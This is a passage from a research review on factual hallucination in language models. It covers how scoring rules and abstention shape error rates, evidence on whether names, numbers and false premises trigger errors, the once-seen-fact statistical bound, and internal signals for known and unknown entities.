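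An adjustment of that size can reverse a comparison between answer types. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions that ask for a full date and 100 that ask for a quantity. It gets 60 dates exactly right and only the year right in another 20. It gets 50 quantities exactly right and another 25 within 5% of the correct figure.

| Scoring rule | Wrong dates | Wrong quantities | Worse type |
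|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date, exact quantity | 40% | 50% | Quantities |
| Exact date, quantity within 5% | 40% | 25% | Dates |
| Correct year, quantity within 5% | 20% | 25% | Quantities |

Each of the three rules suits some purpose. A historian may need only the year, while someone filling in a legal form needs the day. Shen and colleagues don't mention a margin of error for quantities. If they required exact values, a more lenient rule would have widened the gap between quantities and dates in their probe. If they allowed a margin, part of the gap may come from the scoring.

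The way a program compares text can matter just as much. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, scored the same answers in several ways, including an exact match with the reference and a match in meaning, which a trained model judged. On 1,000 questions about major events, two small open models changed places:

| Model | Match in meaning | Exact match |
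|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 57.1% | 26.6% |
| RedPajama 7B | 42.6% | 33.7% |

The same reversal occurred on the other two question sets. Alpaca's answers often contained the right words along with extra ones, and exact-match scoring counts such answers as wrong.

Dates are particularly prone to this problem because people write them in many ways. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), a simple text comparison failed when a model wrote "11th of November 1995" instead of "11-11-1995", even though the prompt had specified a format. The researchers built a separate program to match dates, which also let them measure how far off each answer was. The largest error was more than 300 years, which an ordinary error rate would count the same as an error of one day.

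### Questions that depend on time

Many tests of "temporal knowledge" put the date in the question and ask for a name. One example from Wallat and colleagues is "Which film won seven Oscars in 1994?" The correct answer is *Schindler's List*, but a model answered *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars a year later. Sorting by type of answer counts this as a wrong title, although the underlying mistake is about the year. Error rates by answer type can therefore miss some confusion about dates.

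Wallat and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on how detailed the questions were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, scored 75.6% on questions about major events between 1987 and 2007, but 30.5% on detailed questions from news reports of the same period. On a third set, covering 2010 to 2020, accuracy rose until the middle of the decade and then fell for the most recent years. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tests newer open models in several languages, also reports generally lower accuracy on more contemporary questions. Date questions about recent events could therefore make dates look harder than they are.

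Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, checked a name and a date in the same answer. They generated questions automatically from databases that record when each fact was true, such as the term of every president. For example, a model might have to name the president of Brazil whose term ended four months before May 1, 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, and the researchers also checked whether the model gave January 1, 2019 as the end of his term.

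In a test, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, gave a correct answer with a false date in an average of 21.7% of cases. In one case, a model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. A test that scored only the name would have missed this error. The results are fairly direct evidence for the common view that a mostly right answer can contain a wrong date.

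However, the figure leaves out answers with a wrong name, so it doesn't show that dates are less reliable than names in general. Some dates also required arithmetic instead of recall. In the Brazilian example, a model can work out January 1, 2019 from the question itself. GPT-4o turned the database queries into ordinary English correctly 91.5% of the time, so some of the questions may have been faulty.

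### Abstention and newer models

A model can lower its error rate by learning more facts or by declining to answer more often. SimpleQA separates the two by counting answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The differences between models are large:

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
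| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA Verified | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SimpleQA Verified | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but also far fewer right ones. When they did answer, Claude was right 54.1% of the time and GPT-5 53.8%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama abstained more, so it gave false answers to 30.0% of questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

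Accuracy has risen quickly since these models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores for 2026 models also depend on when they were tested. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and it retired its earlier scores. Before this change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The average among the retested models fell from 15% to under 1% with the new instruction. Epoch AI's scores now measure what a model can recall when encouraged to guess, and are a poor guide to how often it would mislead a user who hadn't asked for guesses.

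Another test reports accuracy separately from how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the proportion of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2% for an unreleased Google model, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

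The 4.2% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Since the model answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, that group is at most 55% of the total. False answers therefore make up at most about 2.3% of all questions. A user of such a model would see few false answers but many refusals.

However, not all newer models abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra declined to answer 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra declined none.

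None of these results for 2026 models separates dates from names, quantities and places. A comparison that does will have to report how often each model abstains on each type. GPT-4o refused about 2.5% of questions of every type in the FactNet probe, so refusals barely affected how the types ranked. But suppose a newer model can answer 50 of 100 date questions and 80 of 100 place questions. If it declines to answer 45 of the 50 date questions it can't answer and gets the other five wrong, its error rate for dates is 5%. If it guesses wrongly on all 20 of the place questions it can't answer, its error rate for places is 20%, even though it knows more places than dates.

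## Names, numbers and false details in the prompt

The error rates above are for details that a model writes. To test whether a detail in the prompt also causes errors, researchers need prompts that differ only in that detail. The study that deals most directly with names and numbers as triggers doesn't compare such prompts. Most of the tests that do, or come close, use prompts containing something false.

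### The Gemma trigger study

In *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) looked for features of a question that make a wrong answer more likely. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They report taking 100 questions from each of two public collections, HaluEval and TruthfulQA (which asks about popular misconceptions), and putting each question into three formats, for a total of 600 prompts. The formats were an open question, a multiple-choice question with two wrong options, and a list from which the model had to pick the odd one out.

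They then tagged the prompts for five features: modifiers, named entities, numbers, negation and exceptions. An exception is a question about an unusual case, such as which metal is liquid at room temperature. The rate for each feature is the fraction of prompts containing it that the model answered wrongly. These are the rates for open questions:

| Feature | 2B, HaluEval | 2B, TruthfulQA | 27B, HaluEval | 27B, TruthfulQA |
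|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | 84.76% | 89.12% | 77.24% | 86.19% |
| Named entities | 83.87% | 89.01% | 76.43% | 88.46% |
| Numbers | 83.16% | 96.00% | 76.32% | 94.00% |
| Negation | 70.00% | 91.67% | 80.00% | 95.83% |
| Exceptions | 100.00% | 94.44% | 80.00% | 90.74% |

Lamba and colleagues conclude that modifiers, names and numbers consistently trigger hallucinations. They give hallucination rates of 83.87% to 93.96% for named entities across all models and both collections, but their table shows rates as low as 76.43%. Their range for modifiers also leaves out the larger models' lower rates.

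Even with the correct ranges, these figures can't show that names or numbers cause errors. The rates are high for every feature, and for the 27B model on HaluEval they all lie between 76% and 80%. Hard questions would produce similarly high rates whatever words they contained.

The features also overlap. One of the paper's examples of a number question is "How many satellites does Mars currently have?" It also contains a name and modifiers, because Lamba and colleagues count verbs and adverbs as modifiers. A wrong answer would therefore raise the rates for all three features. The question contains no number and the model has to supply one, so the category mixes numbers in the prompt with numbers in the answer.

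Nearly every question has a verb, so the rate for modifiers is close to the error rate for all questions. A rate of 84.76% requires more than 100 questions, and the published figures fit 500 questions per collection. If that is the real number, 479 of the HaluEval questions had a modifier, 403 had a name and 190 had a number, but only 10 had a negation and five had an exception. The 100% rate for exceptions would then mean five wrong answers out of five.

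The study gives no error rate for questions without each feature. If the reconstruction is right, 97 HaluEval questions had no name, and the 2B model got between 70% and 92% of them wrong. It got 83.87% of the questions with names wrong, so names may have raised the error rate, lowered it or had no effect. The best hint of an effect is for numbers in TruthfulQA, where the 2B model would have missed 48 of 50 questions. On HaluEval, however, the error rate was slightly lower for questions with numbers than for those with modifiers or names.

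Lamba and colleagues also report that names and modifiers cause the most errors in questions of 10 to 30 tokens. But the percentages in their table of question lengths appear to be shares of all questions of a given length, including those without the feature being measured. For the 2B model on HaluEval, the figure for numbers rises from 10.5% in the shortest questions to 50.5% in those of 20 to 29 tokens. Longer questions contain more numbers, which probably explains much of that rise.

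### Changing one detail

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that could be used for a better test. A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. To find out whether "50 metres" causes the mistake, a researcher could change only the distance, to "5 kilometres". The right answer would still be to drive, so any change in the error rate would come from the distance.

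This is harder to do with names in factual questions. Replacing Marie Curie with a little-known chemist in "When was Marie Curie born?" changes the right answer as well as the name. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by inventing names, adding a false premise, or using arithmetic problems in which the name doesn't matter.

### Invented names

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, asked 13 models about things that don't exist. They mixed words from real names to make 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked them against databases of real names. They also had language models think up 1,950 businesses, events and products, and searched the web to make sure none existed. The right response is to abstain, and a response that treats the thing as real counts as a false acceptance. A model judged the responses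 and agreed with people about 95% of the time.

The *HalluLens* preprint gives separate results for the two kinds of name. The last column below comes from a different part of the test, which has 5,000 answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted thought-up names | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
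| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

An invented name can lead to a false description, since no model would describe *Penapis lusitanica* unless somebody had mentioned it. All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than made-up ones. The real words in the mixed names may explain this, but the two sets also cover different subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's low rates may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, since it also refused most questions that had an answer.

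For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", that don't occur in a collection of more than three billion documents. They asked some models directly whether each one existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model failed to abstain, for a subset of the invented terms.

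| Model | Does it exist? | When? | Where? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 14.1% | 27.1% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 7.0% | 19.2% | 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 55.0% | 72.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |

Every column uses the same terms, so the differences must come from the questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recognised an invented term when asked about it directly, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained about two in five. Both Gemini models invented dates less often than places or meanings. GPT-4o's recall was worst for dates in the tests by Shen and colleagues, so the details that models get wrong most often aren't necessarily the ones they invent most often.

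A model that abstains can still give false information. Jung and Gonen found some in 11 of the 64 abstentions they checked, usually about something related. They tested models without web search, which they note often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because the search finds nothing.

### False numbers and other false premises

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,084 prompts in which the false detail is a number. They ask for more items than exist, as in "List 2 continents that contain the letter 'v'", when no continent's name contains that letter. The prompts also tell the model to write "no response" if it can't answer.

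A separate set of 1,014 prompts comes close to a control. Those prompts ask how many items meet a condition and then ask for a list, without stating a number in advance. The results for five of the 14 models show what the false number does and doesn't change:

| Model | Answered despite the false number | False items in those lists | False items in lists without a false number |
|---|---|---|---|
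| GPT-4 | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 80% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 88% | 78% |

GPT-4 accepted the false number in about two prompts out of five. When it gave a list, about the same proportion of items were false as in its lists for ordinary questions. Models of that generation were bad at such lists even without a false number in the prompt. The test therefore shows that models often fail to reject a false number, but it is weaker evidence that the number makes their lists less accurate. The comparison is also inexact because the two sets of prompts differ in wording and GPT-4 answered almost all of the ordinary questions. A stricter test would ask for one, two and three items from the same category.

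Ravichander and colleagues also tested false links between real names. They chose 1,500 pairs of well-known people whose lives didn't overlap and asked models about their "famous meeting". GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B described almost none of these meetings, while Mistral 7B described 68%. An impossible meeting may be easier to spot than a missing continent, and the test includes no real meetings, so a model that denied every meeting would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show that false numbers mislead GPT-4 more than false claims about people do.

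*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which has better controls, gave 17 models 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy, along with similar requests that had a solution. The models wrote code with no valid basis for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they did something sensible without refusing, such as correcting a misspelled name. On the solvable requests, 95% of responses were correct and only one in 1,547 was a wrongful refusal, so general caution or incompetence can't explain the difference. The rate of baseless code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for the much older CodeLlama 7B.

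False details can also be harmful in medicine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put fabricated details into clinical prompts and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on one. Error rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the instructions. An instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on prompts that already contained hallucinated content and found that successful correction was relatively rare, though larger models corrected more.

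### Swapping names and numbers

None of these tests shows whether an ordinary, true name or number causes errors. Arithmetic problems can test this more cleanly, because changing Carla to Zainabu in a problem about apples doesn't change the solution. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names, the numbers or both in school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed close to the original when only the names changed and fell more when the numbers changed.

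Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, extended this design to nine languages and newer models. In the versions shown here, they also added an irrelevant sentence to each problem. These are the accuracies in English:

| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 91.7% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 93.3% | 88.0% |
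| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 96.2% | 93.2% |

The irrelevant sentence may explain some of the decline in both columns, but not why accuracy fell more with new numbers than with new names. The new numbers may also have made the sums harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the *GSM-Symbolic* problems on 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight of them. The replacement numbers tended to be larger than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Xu and colleagues built their problems in a similar way, so the size of the numbers may matter there too. These are mistakes in calculation, so they are weak evidence about whether a number in a question makes a model recall a fact incorrectly.

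The name swaps also leave out rare names, because Xu and colleagues asked native speakers for locally familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2023) describes a swap better suited to the question, for tests in which the model answers from a passage. It replaces a name throughout the passage, question and answer with another of the same type, including personal names of African origin. The passage still contains the answer, so the swap can test whether a model reads less accurately when a name is unfamiliar, but not whether it recalls less.

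Most of the evidence on rare names and recall comes from comparing different people or things. Jung and Gonen compared invented names and terms with common real ones, which appear at least 500 times in their document collection, and rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times. Across eight models, abstention rates for invented names correlated strongly with those for rare names (0.78) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found many refusals for groups of little-known names and almost none for famous ones, but some models never refused and always wrote a confident biography. Rare and famous names also differ in other ways, including how much people have written about them.

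*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) avoided that problem by changing the model's internal state instead of the prompt. The researchers found signals inside Gemma 2 2B that distinguish names it recognises from names it doesn't. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model refused almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made refusals slightly less common and could produce a hallucination. This is causal evidence that recognising a name affects whether a small model answers, but it doesn't show that rare names make its answers less accurate.

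In another test, Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Models from four companies chose the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Many of these errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

A direct test of recall would be to ask about the same person under two names. "When was Mark Twain born?" and "When was Samuel Langhorne Clemens born?" have the same answer, but the pen name is much more familiar.

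### Which features have controlled support

The evidence is strongest for false premises and weakest for the features in the Gemma study:

| Feature of the prompt | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| A false or impossible premise | Controlled: models did far worse than on similar solvable requests, and invented answers more often when a question took an invented thing's existence for granted |
| Different numbers in an arithmetic problem | Controlled, but the effect varies by model and comes partly from larger numbers |
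| Different familiar names in an arithmetic problem | Controlled, with little effect |
| A rare name instead of a familiar one | Correlation between rarity and abstention, plus an internal intervention in one small model |
| Any name, number, modifier, negation or exception | Correlation only, with similar error rates for most features |

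## Why rare and arbitrary facts are hard for models

Models refused more often when asked about little-known names than famous ones, but that comparison can't explain why rare facts are hard. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proposed a statistical reason. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 even if that comparison never appeared in its training text. It can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, because other people's birthdays give no clue to it. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary.

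Many names, dates and numbers are arbitrary, but not all. US presidential elections, for example, take place in years divisible by four.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a birthday as its main example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

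### The once-seen-fact bound

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model's error rate can't fall below a lower bound. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The bound depends mainly on the once-seen share, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples, divided by the total number of examples.

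Suppose a training collection has 100 million sentences, each giving one person's birthday. One million famous people appear 80 times each, and 20 million others appear once each. The once-seen share, meaning the share of sentences about people who appear only once, is 20%, even though those people make up about 95% of the people in the collection.

This share predicts errors because it estimates how much is missing from the collection. If a fifth of the sentences are about someone who appears nowhere else, then about a fifth of any further sentences from the same source will be about someone new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the source will write about new people at the same rate, and it can only guess their birthdays. It may still be correct about the birthdays that appear once, since it could in principle memorise them all.

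For a model that answers questions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. In the example, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with no miscalibration would get at least 18.0% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%. With one million training sentences instead of 100 million, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. With 10,000, it falls below zero and no longer rules out any error rate.

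Miscalibration measures how far a model's probabilities depart from actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. In this bound, miscalibration covers only the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. It is the difference between the model's total probability for those answers and how often they occur in text from the same source. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small, because a model with a large difference could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

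Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. In a test on birthdays, half the statements give the real date and half give a random wrong one. The model counts as accepting a statement if it would write that date with a probability above 1/364. For someone absent from the training text, a calibrated model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, so it rejects them all, including the real one. If such people make up 20% of the test, the model misclassifies the true half of the statements about them, or 10% of the total. The proof shows that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in classifying, so the model would write a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time.

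The bound requires strong assumptions:

- Every training statement is true.
- The examples are independent draws from one source, and the test questions follow the same distribution.
- Each question has one right answer (apart from "I don't know"), which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

False statements in the training text would probably raise the error rate. Patterns would lower it, because the model could then guess better than chance about people it had no information about.

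### Predictions for names, dates and numbers

Kalai and Vempala show that a separate bound applies to each type of fact, based on the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. The theory therefore doesn't predict that dates are inherently less reliable than names. A model should rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents, while a local councillor's birthday may appear in one or none.

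The number of possible answers also matters, because a model with no information is more likely to guess correctly when there are few. The table below assumes that 20% of the questions concern facts absent from the training text, that the model answers all the others correctly, and that every possible answer is equally likely.

| Detail | Possible answers | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day and month of birth | 365 | 19.9% |
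| Month of birth | 12 | 18.3% |
| A basketball player's position | 5 | 16.0% |
| A yes-or-no fact | 2 | 10.0% |

In practice the possible answers are rarely equally likely, and lenient scoring of quantities also makes a lucky guess more likely.

These predictions fit Shen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o made the most errors on dates and people and the fewest on places. But the fit is loose, because nobody has measured what share of the facts behind each group of questions appears only once in the training data.

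The theory also predicts few errors for facts that most sources repeat. Kalai and Vempala give the example of academic references, few of which should appear only once because even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' websites and in several indexes. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, although invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

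### Abstention and grading

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the bound. Suppose the model in the birthday example answers correctly for everyone in its training text and abstains on the remaining 20% of questions. If the training text always gives a date, the model abstains where the text would not, so its miscalibration is 20%. Subtracting this 20% from 18.0% puts the minimum error rate below zero. Errors are therefore unavoidable only for a model that keeps imitating its training text. Developers can train a model to abstain, though this makes it somewhat less well calibrated.

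Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the version of the theory without questions to study how often a model produces statements that weren't in its training text. They prove that any model that produces such statements will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that adding more training text can't by itself prevent this. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't cover new statements that a model can derive from a rule, such as a correct sum.

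Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants guess when they could abstain because of the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess can only help the score, even if it has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. A specific guess such as "September 30" can also earn a point that "sometime in autumn" can't.

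They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and with 90% it costs nine. (For 75%, the formula gives three points, although the paper prints two.)

The effect of this change would depend on the type of detail. Suppose a model is 60% sure of a person's birthplace and 10% sure of her date of birth. Under right-or-wrong grading, it should answer both questions. With a threshold of 50%, it would gain 0.2 points on average by naming the place and lose 0.8 by giving the date, so it should give only the birthplace.

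Kalai and colleagues base their argument about grading on incentives. They didn't train two versions of a model under different grading rules to compare how much each one guessed.

### Tests with controlled and natural frequency

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration rose too. A record counted as false if the combination wasn't real, so the rate doesn't distinguish wrong years from wrong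 directors.

Researchers fine-tuned language models on short biographies. When they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucinations fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in six of eight setups. Repetition made the models overconfident about the repeated facts, a form of miscalibration, so they produced fewer new and false combinations of details.

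Two studies from 2023 found that ordinary models knew much more about popular subjects, according to *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026). Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often the people and things in two public question sets appeared in a training collection, while Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Kandpal and colleagues also found that larger models improved mainly on popular facts.

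Newer models still make errors in tests on obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues asked three language models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, more than three-quarters of them from the least viewed group. When they checked the individual facts against Wikipedia, they found that even the most advanced models hallucinated.

Obscure subjects are also harder to check. As with the ChatGPT biographies, a true detail may be missing from Wikipedia, so the researchers excluded the shortest articles and added other pages as evidence. Obscure subjects also share names more often. Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a model may describe the wrong one accurately.

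### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Rare facts could be hard because a model never stored them or because it can't retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the missing detail and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question instead. They tested recall with four questions that left out the passage. Two asked for the detail, and two gave the detail and asked for the subject.

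GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. For the strongest models, storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but recall often differed by more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

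Recall was measured more strictly than storage, though. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall only 66%. The definitions alone could therefore produce a large gap between storage and recall, but they don't so easily explain why rarity affected recall much more than storage, or why reasoning helped.

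Smaller models also seem to have some trace of the right answer when they get a fact wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that models made with at least 95% confidence, and ranked all next tokens by the probability the model gave them. In Mistral 7B, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 6 for common facts and 42 for rare ones. In Qwen 8B, the median for rare facts was 16. The models choose from tens of thousands of tokens, so even rank 42 is far better than chance, although the token may rank highly only because it begins a plausible answer.

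These results limit what the once-seen-fact bound can explain about recent models. The bound concerns facts that are absent from the training text, but Wikipedia facts are usually present, often in several copies. When GPT-5 gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has probably failed to recall the fact. The bound is more relevant to details that appear in few public documents, such as the birthday of someone without a Wikipedia article.

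### Comparing types of detail at the same frequency

The studies above don't settle whether models would still get dates wrong more often than places if both were equally common in the training text, because they compare popular and obscure subjects, not different details that appear equally often. Page views measure interest in a subject and may be a poor guide to how often a particular detail about it appears. Marie Curie's name, for example, appears in a vast number of documents, but far fewer mention the year she moved to Paris.

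In theory, if two details are both absent from the training text, a model should guess wrong more often on the one with more possible answers. This difference should shrink for details that appear so often that the model has learned them all, or if the model declines to answer instead of guessing.

To test this, researchers could take a model with public training data and count how many documents state each person's birth date and how many state their birthplace. They could then compare error rates for dates and places with similar counts. Calderon and colleagues recorded page visits and balanced the types of detail, which is part of what this test needs, but they would still have to count mentions of each fact.

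### Signals for known and unknown names

Gemma 2 has internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, which help explain when a model answers and when it refuses. *Do I Know This Entity?* located them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. The researchers asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost exclusively for one group.

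The best features worked for all four types of subject. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening the "unknown" signal made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this signal sharply reduced refusals about unknown subjects. Strengthening the signals had similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

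The "known" and "unknown" signals also affect how the model retrieves facts. Later parts of the network normally retrieve information about a name by attending to its position in the text. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made them attend less to that position, even when the subject was known, while strengthening the "known" signal made them attend to it more.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a related mechanism in which features that promote refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar subjects suppress them. When researchers activated the familiar-subject features for a made-up person, the model stopped refusing and named an apparently random sport for him. Suppressing those features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to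 make it refuse to answer about Jordan, so these signals are only part of the mechanism.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse instead. The model had declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. Moderately famous names may therefore be especially risky, because the model can recognise the name and answer without having the correct fact.

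### Errors that rarity doesn't explain

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found more evidence of errors about familiar subjects. The researchers separated errors that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. Giving the city where a politician made her career as her birthplace would be an error of the first type. They then compared subjects by Wikipedia page views:

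| Result | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, drawing on knowledge of the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, without such knowledge | 94% | 34% |

Errors were much less common for popular subjects, as the theory predicts. But 29% of their errors drew on real knowledge of the subject, compared with about 1% of errors about the least viewed subjects. If most people ask about popular subjects, users may see this kind of error more often than tests of obscure facts suggest.

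In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the facts behind models' errors, to check whether the right fact was always missing or scarce in the training text, as it would be if rarity explained every error. They distinguish three origins: the right fact was in the text (type A), a wrong fact was there or the model took a fact out of context (type B), or neither was there and the model made something up (type C). One error can be both type A and type B.

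The errors about US senators' education were often type A. The researchers examined 500 cases from OLMo and several Llama models, and found that the text collection used for the Llama models often contained the senator's real college. But they checked only whether the fact was present, not how often it appeared, so it may still have been rare. The questions were also unusual. Each was about whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the right answer was always no. A model that began with "yes" then had to name someone. It also had to recall a person from a college, and Calderon and colleagues found recall to be weaker in that direction.

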